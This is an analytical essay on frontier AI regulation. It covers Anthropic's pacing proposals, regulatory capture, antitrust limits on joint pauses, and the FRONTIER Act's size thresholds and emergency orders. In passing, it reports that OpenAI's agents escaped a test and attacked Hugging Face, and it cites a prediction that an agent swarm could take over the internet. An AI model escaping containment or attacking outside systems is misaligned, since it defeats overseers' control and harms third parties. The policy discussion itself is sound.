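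His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and proposed slowing development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the plan. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on development, and governments would eventually extend the limits worldwide. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support.

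On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for legislation, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit the models. The authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable, under a defined procedure.
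3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security measures.

Anthropic has asked for rules, and OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules. The industry as a whole has been less willing. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed basic documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how large parts of the technology industry fought it. An OpenAI executive warned that the bill might slow progress.

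### Who would bear the cost

In a Townhall column, Erick Erickson makes the simplest version of the cost argument, which is that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up cannot. Erickson disclosed that he had used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to write nearly all of the column, so it is more useful as an example of the accusation than as a source of facts.

The main proposals exempt most start-ups, so the cost of complying falls on large firms. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties under it, however large its model. In June the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Jay Obernolte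 and Lori Trahan, circulated an earlier discussion draft whose binding duties fell on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported.

A mandatory slowdown mainly delays developers, and it helps a leader only if the law reaches all of its serious rivals. Suppose two developers each need six months to build a new generation of models, and one is three months ahead. If both must wait 90 days before using each model to build the next, a generation takes both of them about nine months, and the leader stays three months ahead. Now suppose a third developer is six months behind the leader and outside the law. It gains three months on the leader with every generation and catches up after two. This example exaggerates the effect, because developers could do other useful work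 during the wait.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his sequel, asked the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to end remote access from China to data centres. He also wanted stronger measures against distillation, which is training a model on the output of another developer's model. He said a longer lead over China would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully. That lead would also protect them from low-cost competition.

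Who benefits from a waiting period also depends on which models it covers. Anthropic has begun to apply a 14-day waiting period to itself, but only for new models that advance the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a law used that definition, only the leading company would have to wait, and its rivals would catch up. A leader seeking protection would prefer a law that made each developer wait whenever its new model was a large improvement on its previous one, because that would keep the companies in their current order.

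### Open-weight rivals and voluntary costs

Several critics suspect that the proposed safety rules are really aimed at open-weight models. Townhall says Meta is the most exposed competitor and estimates that its open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The American Conservative adds the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM and DeepSeek, which compete on price. China's Global Times, which Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies".

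Meta could easily pay for an audit, having made more than $60 billion in profit in the previous year. Its difficulty would be that nobody can recall a model's parameters once thousands of people have downloaded them. A regulator can order Anthropic to switch off a model on Anthropic's servers, but it can stop a dangerous open-weight model only before publication. Rules that let the authorities block models would therefore burden open-weight developers more. This would be true even if the people writing the rules cared only about safety, since a model that nobody can recall is also harder to make safe.

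Restricting these models can also make people less safe. The American Conservative points out that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight GLM to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face could not use Claude because of restrictions on cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January, though no law required the delay. Amodei called this delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

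Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company that restrains itself gains a competitive advantage if the state then imposes the same restraint on everyone else, and calls this a classic case of raising rivals' costs. The argument fits the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted first and then wanted governments to require of its competitors. It fits the waiting period less well, because the law that Amodei proposes would make Anthropic wait at least four times as long as it does now.

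Share prices are weak evidence of whether investors expected the rules to protect Anthropic. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier in November, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that they rose 5 percent on the day the sequel appeared. Investors who expected protection would have bid the price up, but the shares had also swung widely in their first week of trading. The essay also contained other commercial news. Its account of how quickly Anthropic now builds its own software with Claude contributed to falls in the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, according to Mynavi News.

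### Motive and the reality of the risk

The leaders might still believe in the danger even if they would gain from the rules. David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, doesn't rest his case on bad faith. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In an accompanying newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". On this view, even a sincere executive shouldn't decide how the government restrains his own company.

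Both sides of this question can cite Anthropic's past conduct. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed actions that seemed to contradict the company's warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new safety policy that dropped commitments to slow or stop unilaterally. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He added that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. For example, his list included Anthropic's support for export controls, which also hamper its Chinese competitors.

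None of this determines whether advanced AI is dangerous. The evidence about what AI agents can do would be the same if Amodei sold all his shares tomorrow. Il Foglio makes a more useful objection about that evidence, which readers can assess without knowing Amodei's motives. It accepts that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which three separate accounts document, but says Amodei doesn't explain why this leads him to predict that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

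Companies can also have a legitimate commercial reason to want rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts the technology for a particular use. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the product less safe. An appropriate standard for both firms can leave both better off than no regulation and make the product safer and better performing, because it commits each firm to do its part. This could look like capture to someone who knew only that the firms had asked for regulation and profited from it, but the public would gain too.

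### Why an agreement to slow down may need legal cover

That model concerns firms that work on the same product. Competitors face a different problem, which a simple example can show. Suppose each of two developers can work carefully or fast, and each receives the following payoff:

| | Rival works carefully | Rival works fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer works carefully** | 3 | 1 |
| **Developer works fast** | 4 | 2 |

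A developer's payoff is 1 higher if it works fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore work fast and receive 2, although each would receive 3 if both worked carefully. A rule that made both work carefully would raise both payoffs without giving either developer an advantage.

The same table describes price fixing if "carefully" means charging a high price and "fast" means undercutting the rival. In both cases the firms profit by restraining each other, but the public gets a safer product in the original case and a more expensive one under price fixing.

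Both kinds of agreement raise concerns under American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they won't consider any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output generally fall into this group. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

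A court might reject safety as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results.

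The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. If each company decides alone to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still works much like a joint restraint. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. The companies could then face triple damages, class actions, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who don't have to follow a federal decision not to prosecute.

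Amodei acknowledged the problem in September and asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. In a post that Townhall quotes, David Sacks replied, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

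Sacks is right that a company can admit evaluators or slow down without consulting its rivals, and Anthropic has since done both. He is less convincing if he means that the legal problem is invented. Felstead, who has no stake in Anthropic's case for a waiver, thinks the company's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a joint pause under current law. A company that pauses alone may also achieve little. In 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

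A waiver is dangerous because of what the companies might discuss under it. Holland & Knight reports that Amodei suggested coordinating on the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A cartel would want to control the same things. The American Conservative argues that a joint slowdown would let unprofitable companies cut their spending without fear that a rival would overtake them. Talks about when each company will reach a safety checkpoint could also reveal when it plans to launch its next product.

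The American Conservative draws two historical comparisons. Railway companies once lobbied for the publication of freight rates, which let them catch any company that secretly undercut the others. Embedded evaluators could expose cheating in a similar way, but only if they passed commercial information to the other companies; reporting safety failures to a regulator doesn't help anyone fix prices. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high. He tried to limit his plan to firms with at least 50 employees, so exempting small firms doesn't by itself make a scheme harmless.

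A statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem. As Felstead notes, a company that stops work because the law requires it is not conspiring with its competitors. The companies also would not need to negotiate the terms among themselves. All five principles in Amodei's sequel could be enacted by statute. Holland & Knight thinks that existing protections, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly cover pacing agreements. Felstead would support only a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies, with conditions that stop them from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

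### Using safety to avoid regulation

Other critics accuse the companies of corrosive capture, the use of industry influence to weaken or block rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how technologies that companies present as protective can also help them escape the law. They take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied file-sharing software designed to get round copyright law. Yew and Judge distinguish "mechanisms of avoidance", which make existing rules easier to escape, from "mechanisms of change", which influence future rules.

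Encryption can help a company avoid obligations. A messaging service that can't read its users' messages protects their privacy, and it also avoids the cost of searching those messages for the police or a regulator. Google made a related argument in its response to the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act. It said that companies should prioritize technologies that protect privacy, and that doing so would make it harder to prove compliance with the draft's rules on data or to give the authorities direct access to datasets.

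Yew and Judge treat safety evaluations as a mechanism of change. Companies promise to adopt stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability level, and they present the tests as rigorous enough to support such promises. When governments propose binding rules, the same companies say the science of testing is too young to support them. OpenAI called it "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then do more research on evaluations, which gives the voluntary promises more authority while binding laws are delayed.

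Automated safety training, in which companies use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, may also make it harder to identify a person or company that is responsible when something goes wrong.

Yew and Judge show how companies could benefit from safety work and quote companies using it in arguments about regulation. They do not argue that these technologies fail to protect people. They also don't show that the companies' arguments changed a particular law, so their evidence falls short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The companies may also have been right that the science was young. Anthropic's later demand for mandatory testing is hard to explain as part of a fixed plan to delay regulation, though the company could still try to influence what the tests require.

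Another argument against oversight appeals to competition between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says companies and governments claim that a nation must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race, which it calls "Regulation Sacrifice". It argues that weaker oversight defeats the national security goals that supposedly justify it. InfoCom reports that Donald Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. The companies that want light rules benefit from his position, but he may hold it for his own reasons.

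Spending on lobbying doesn't show what kind of rules a company wants. Il Foglio reports that organisations of all kinds declared $5.3 billion of federal lobbying in 2025, and concludes that companies can't be spending so much to obtain fewer rules. The total doesn't support that conclusion, because companies also pay lobbyists to weaken bills, win exemptions and obtain government contracts.

A rule can also look strict but have little force. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom federal regulators station inside large banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in a proposal for mandatory government testing before release. The testers could not block a model, and if they missed a deadline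 the developer could release it anyway, so an understaffed agency would have little influence.

### Applying both accusations to Anthropic's draft bill

Critics have accused Anthropic of both kinds of capture over its position on state laws. In 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* called this an attempt to burden his rivals. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly given members of Congress a draft federal bill that would override some state laws. This time critics accused the company of protecting itself from regulation.

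A company's preferred wording for a bill is better evidence of its motives than its general support for safety, because each provision imposes identifiable burdens. A company that wants barriers to entry would probably ask for duties that cover many smaller competitors and approval procedures that those competitors would struggle to complete. One that wants weak rules would probably ask for narrow duties, limited enforcement and protection from stricter governments. A company that mainly wants safety would probably accept strong enforcement against itself, even of provisions that give it no advantage over its rivals.

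| Provision | If the aim is to keep rivals out | If the aim is to weaken the rules | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Many, including small ones | Few | Only the largest, under the framework on which the draft is based |
| Regular duties | Expensive | Light or voluntary | Testing, public reports, incident reports and regular outside evaluation |
| Power to stop a model | Broad | Narrow | Only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only by order of a federal judge |
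| State laws | Stay in force, adding to costs | Give way to federal law | Override of state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, only the Department of Commerce could ask for the judge's order, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from stopping a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents that leading developers had recently disclosed caused damage on that scale.

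Anthropic could have supported the FRONTIER Act as written, which makes the act a useful comparison for the company's own draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the act in two important ways. It gave the government almost no power to write further rules and less authority to shut down a model in an emergency. It was stronger in other respects, including auditors' access to information. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. He doubted that the draft would make the public safer than no law at all.

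These differences fit the accusation of weakening the rules better than that of keeping out rivals, because start-ups would be exempt and the limits on government power would benefit every large developer. But Anthropic had an innocent reason to want some of the differences. The Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse the powers that the draft left out. That risk would explain the requirement for a judge's order, but not why Congress should override state laws on disclosure and audits.

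Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended that override. As Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and pointed out that some members wouldn't support a bill without limits on state laws. He also said the draft preserved state common law on liability, under which people can sue for harm, and promised to revise the wording to give states a clearer role.

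In his November sequel, Amodei moved further from the draft. He proposed making federal law a minimum in many areas, so that states could be stricter, and keeping companies liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they had followed the safety rules. Townhall had treated his silence about product liability in September as a sign of self-interest, but he had now publicly endorsed liability.

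Congress hasn't enacted Anthropic's draft, so the draft is at most an attempt at capture. Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, much as Amodei now recommends. If Anthropic's lobbyists support that provision in private and accept a strong federal power to stop models, the charge that the company wants weak rules will be much less convincing. It will be much more convincing if they keep asking for the October wording while Amodei calls for stricter rules in public.

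## Equal rules and size thresholds

Applying the same safety rules to every comparable AI company is one safeguard against capture, because it prevents any company from obtaining a rule that burdens only its rivals. But people who ask for equal rules may want the same legal text for everyone, a burden proportional to each company's size, or the same enforcement for every company, and a law can rarely provide all three.

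When compliance costs are fixed, the same rules burden small companies more than large ones. If a safety law costs every developer $10 million over three years, that is 20 percent of revenue for one that earned $50 million in that time, but 0.2 percent for one that earned $5 billion. Fines can be just as uneven. The July text of the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each day that a reporting violation continues. At the maximum rate, the smaller developer's three-year revenue would cover 50 days of fines, and the larger one's would cover more than 13 years.

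A legislature can even out the burden by writing lighter duties for small companies, but then the rules are no longer the same for all. Lighter duties may also reduce safety, because a model isn't less dangerous when its developer earns little. And the more closely a law fits each company's circumstances, the more often officials have to decide what a particular company must do, which gives them chances to favour one. A fixed numerical threshold leaves less room for favouritism, but two nearly identical companies can have very different duties if one is just above it and the other just below.

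### Where the laws draw the line

A coverage threshold is the level of computing power, revenue or spending above which a rule binds a developer. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 used almost the same numbers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). So did the June draft of the federal bill, which Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises. The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk,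 and places extra duties on the developer.

The FRONTIER Act replaced the June draft's revenue threshold with two tiers above a basic level. At the basic level, every developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Very large developers must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

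| Law or proposal | Training computation | Money test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue a year |
| Utah HB 286 (failed) | Over 10^26 | At least $500 million revenue a year |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, as a presumption | None |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue a year |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
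| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to the California law. New York requires safety disclosures and incident reports, but Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

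The July bill would put the heavier duties on a different set of mid-sized companies than the June draft. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue and $600 million in yearly AI spending was below the draft's $500 million revenue line but falls in the bill's large tier. One with $600 million in revenue and $200 million in AI spending was above the draft's line but is outside the large tier, because its AI spending over 36 months is only $600 million. Under the draft, licensed IVOs would have audited developers above the revenue line, whereas the bill requires such audits only for the very large tier. Lobbying over thresholds could produce changes like these, but the numbers don't show who asked for them.

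These tiers may not be final. Trahan outlined her rewrite of the bill on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released its full text.

### Hard cases for the federal tiers

The FRONTIER Act puts a developer in the large tier only if it meets both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A laboratory funded by investors could spend $3 billion on AI in three years, three times the spending threshold, and train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but stay out of the large tier because it had sold nothing. It would not need a safety framework, a yearly audit or registration with the government. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish a report on it either.

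The laboratory would still have to report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could still order it to stop if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. However, officials would have little warning, because the laboratory would not send the government the regular summaries of risks from internal model use that large developers must send.

The revenue condition makes sense for a start-up that can't yet afford compliance staff. Here it exempts a company even though the $10 million bill in the earlier example would be a third of one percent of its spending. Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue condition from the large tier, without adding duties for any company that spends less than $1 billion.

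A company just below the top tier has a different incentive, which is to limit its safety spending. Suppose it has $8 billion in revenue and has spent $9.9 billion on AI over 36 months. The bill counts security and evaluation as AI spending, so another $100 million of safety testing would move the company into the very large tier. It could avoid an IVO by skipping that testing. The incentive is probably weak for a company racing to lead the field, because falling behind would hurt it more than an IVO would. Excluding safety work from the total would remove the incentive, though companies might then relabel other research as safety.

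A company usually couldn't get under the size thresholds by splitting in two, because the bill adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a lawyer could argue that a directly owned subsidiary doesn't count, though the sponsors probably meant to include direct control.

An open-weight developer has the same duties as one that sells access to its model, because publishing a model's parameters counts as deployment, but the rules affect the two differently. The developer of a closed model must report the theft of its parameters within 72 hours, while parameters that are already public can't be stolen. Emergency orders are also less effective against open-weight models, because published parameters can't be recalled. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with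 them, but not someone who has already downloaded the model and runs it independently. Officials who fear such a model therefore have a reason to act before its release, when they know least about how people will use it.

A foreign developer falls under the bill if it operates in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would include a Chinese company selling its model to Americans. Collecting a fine from that company would be difficult, and the bill doesn't require it to appoint a representative in the United States. It may also fall outside the higher tiers, because they count only AI spending in interstate or foreign commerce. A company that pays Chinese engineers and rents a Chinese data centre could argue that this money never entered American commerce, and might then avoid the framework and audit that an American rival with the same budget would need.

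The wording is least clear for a small firm that fine-tunes a large model (trains it further for a particular task). Suppose another company trained an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the small firm fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction of that computation. The bill counts the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning "the developer applies" to an existing model. If the original run counts towards the small firm's total, the firm becomes a frontier developer, with reports to publish and possible fines of $1 million a day. If only its own computation counts, it has no duties, even if its fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards. The definition of a frontier developer favours counting only the firm's own computation, because it refers to an entity that has trained a model using the required amount, but an added sentence in the bill could settle the matter.

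### Thresholds that officials can only raise

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act allows a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not to lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must consider whether an increase is warranted and publish the conclusion and the basis for it.

The section requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it includes the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes the others, taking account of inflation and of advances in algorithms and hardware. Inflation is a good reason to raise a dollar threshold. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a computing threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation, but section 3(f) does not allow the Under Secretary to lower it.

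Suppose a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10^26 operations today and the amount halves every year. After two years it takes 10^26, which is no longer above the threshold. The most advanced models may still be well above the threshold if their developers keep using more computation, but companies a few years behind could build models as dangerous as today's without any duties under the act. Cheaper hardware could also let them stay below the spending thresholds.

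The restriction stops leading companies from persuading the Under Secretary to lower the thresholds so that costly duties fall on smaller rivals. They can still ask for higher thresholds that would exempt some of these leading companies, and only Congress could then lower the thresholds again. Section 3(f) therefore guards against entry-barrier capture but not against corrosive capture.

The EU's AI Act is more flexible, because the European Commission can amend the Act's computing threshold and designate models below it. That flexibility would help a regulator keep up with the technology, but also give companies more reason to lobby the regulator. Congress could compromise by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold for inexpensive duties, such as incident reports, while Congress keeps control of the threshold for licensed audits.

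### Regulating companies rather than models

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds measure computation and money, which are proxies for capability, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, wrote that the Act would set obligations according to what a system can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that computation is a poor proxy and that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their sample wording applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

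Ball and Ramakrishnan draw their main example from OpenAI's o1 models of 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason through a question before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it used more computation to reason. A threshold based on training does not count that extra computation. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have escaped California's SB 1047, which set its threshold at 10^26 operations.

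Training computation is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include computation used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat a run that failed halfway. If a model keeps learning after its release, its training may never end. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't settle these other questions, so a company near the threshold could count in whatever way keeps it below. Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject a threshold based directly on dangerous behaviour, because it would give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour.

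Some risks come from the company as a whole. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe alone might be dangerous together. American law similarly regulates many banks and insurers as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation starts with the product, because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

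Regulating companies also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model or a substantial modification of an old one, and the Under Secretary has 180 days to write criteria for what counts as substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of their systems, with additional reports when they make a decision that could seriously increase risk.

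They consider the objection that a company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that a sham would be obvious in an industry where only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. This is convincing about subsidiaries but less so about accounting. A company that also sells phones or advertising has to decide how much of an engineer's salary counts as advanced AI research, and outsiders would struggle to check the answer.

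The other objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, but argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own. Greater efficiency lets companies fall below a spending threshold just as it does a computing threshold. A law for five to ten companies also risks capture, because those companies would supply much of the regulator's information and a group that small could easily agree on what to ask for.

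The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a combination could be a sensible intermediate step towards regulating companies, but it keeps some of the problems of counting computation. For example, a company could spend $20 billion on hundreds of small models that work together and have no duties under the act, as long as it trained each with fewer than 10^26 operations.

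### Equal enforcement

A company that can't change the text of a law may still get lenient enforcement for itself or harsh enforcement against a rival. The FRONTIER Act gives officials several opportunities to treat companies differently. Large developers must report on risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepts. The bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish these alternative schedules or offer them to other companies. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example to check that it has fixed a problem, without giving written reasons.

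Emergency orders are the strongest power in the bill. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, or restrict the model to particular customers or uses. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. A company with influence over the Secretary alone could therefore hope for leniency or for action against a competitor.

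The Commerce Department's handling of chip exports gives some reason for concern. An export licence works like a waiver, because it permits a sale that the rules would otherwise forbid. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its main rival, AMD, for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Since AMD also received approvals, the figures don't show that the department favoured Nvidia over AMD.

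The Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, raises a more direct question about enforcement. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and a transfer to prosecutors can be a sign of a serious case. In November 2026 the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. These events justify an inquiry but don't prove favouritism.

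Government purchasing gives officials another way to reward or punish a company. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic in February 2026 affected one developer's sales without imposing a safety rule on the whole industry. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. That protection would not cover a refusal to buy from a company because of a political or contractual dispute.

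Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years, Broadband Breakfast reports. Companies valued at $1 billion or more would also need congressional approval. Members of Congress could then favour or punish individual companies, the kind of decision Stigler expected industries to influence with votes and money.

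Written reasons and a right of appeal make unequal treatment easier to challenge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional emergency order. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but also decides the case. Another official may conduct the hearing. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.

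A federal court can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but until then it can review a provisional order only on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose more than six weeks before any court examines the evidence. Amodei considered a delay of about that length substantial even for Anthropic. A small developer could suffer more because its investors and engineers may leave before the case ends, as the conservative newsletter Amuse on X argues. Earlier review would reduce that harm but also require a judge to assess a technical danger while officials are still gathering evidence.

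The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but provisional orders go only to the developer and Congress. A provisional order that expires might never become public. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to explain why one company's model is restricted and a rival's equally dangerous model is not. A company that suspects favouritism would need a common standard for comparing the two decisions. Final orders must apply any methods for assessing risk that the Secretary has published, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. Congress could add that requirement.

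State attorneys general who opt in provide another check, because they can sue a developer for breaking the act's reporting or verification rules even if the federal government does nothing. But a federal lawsuit pauses state lawsuits over the same violations. These can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might protect a favoured company from state lawsuits.

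## What makes an auditor independent: evidence from other industries

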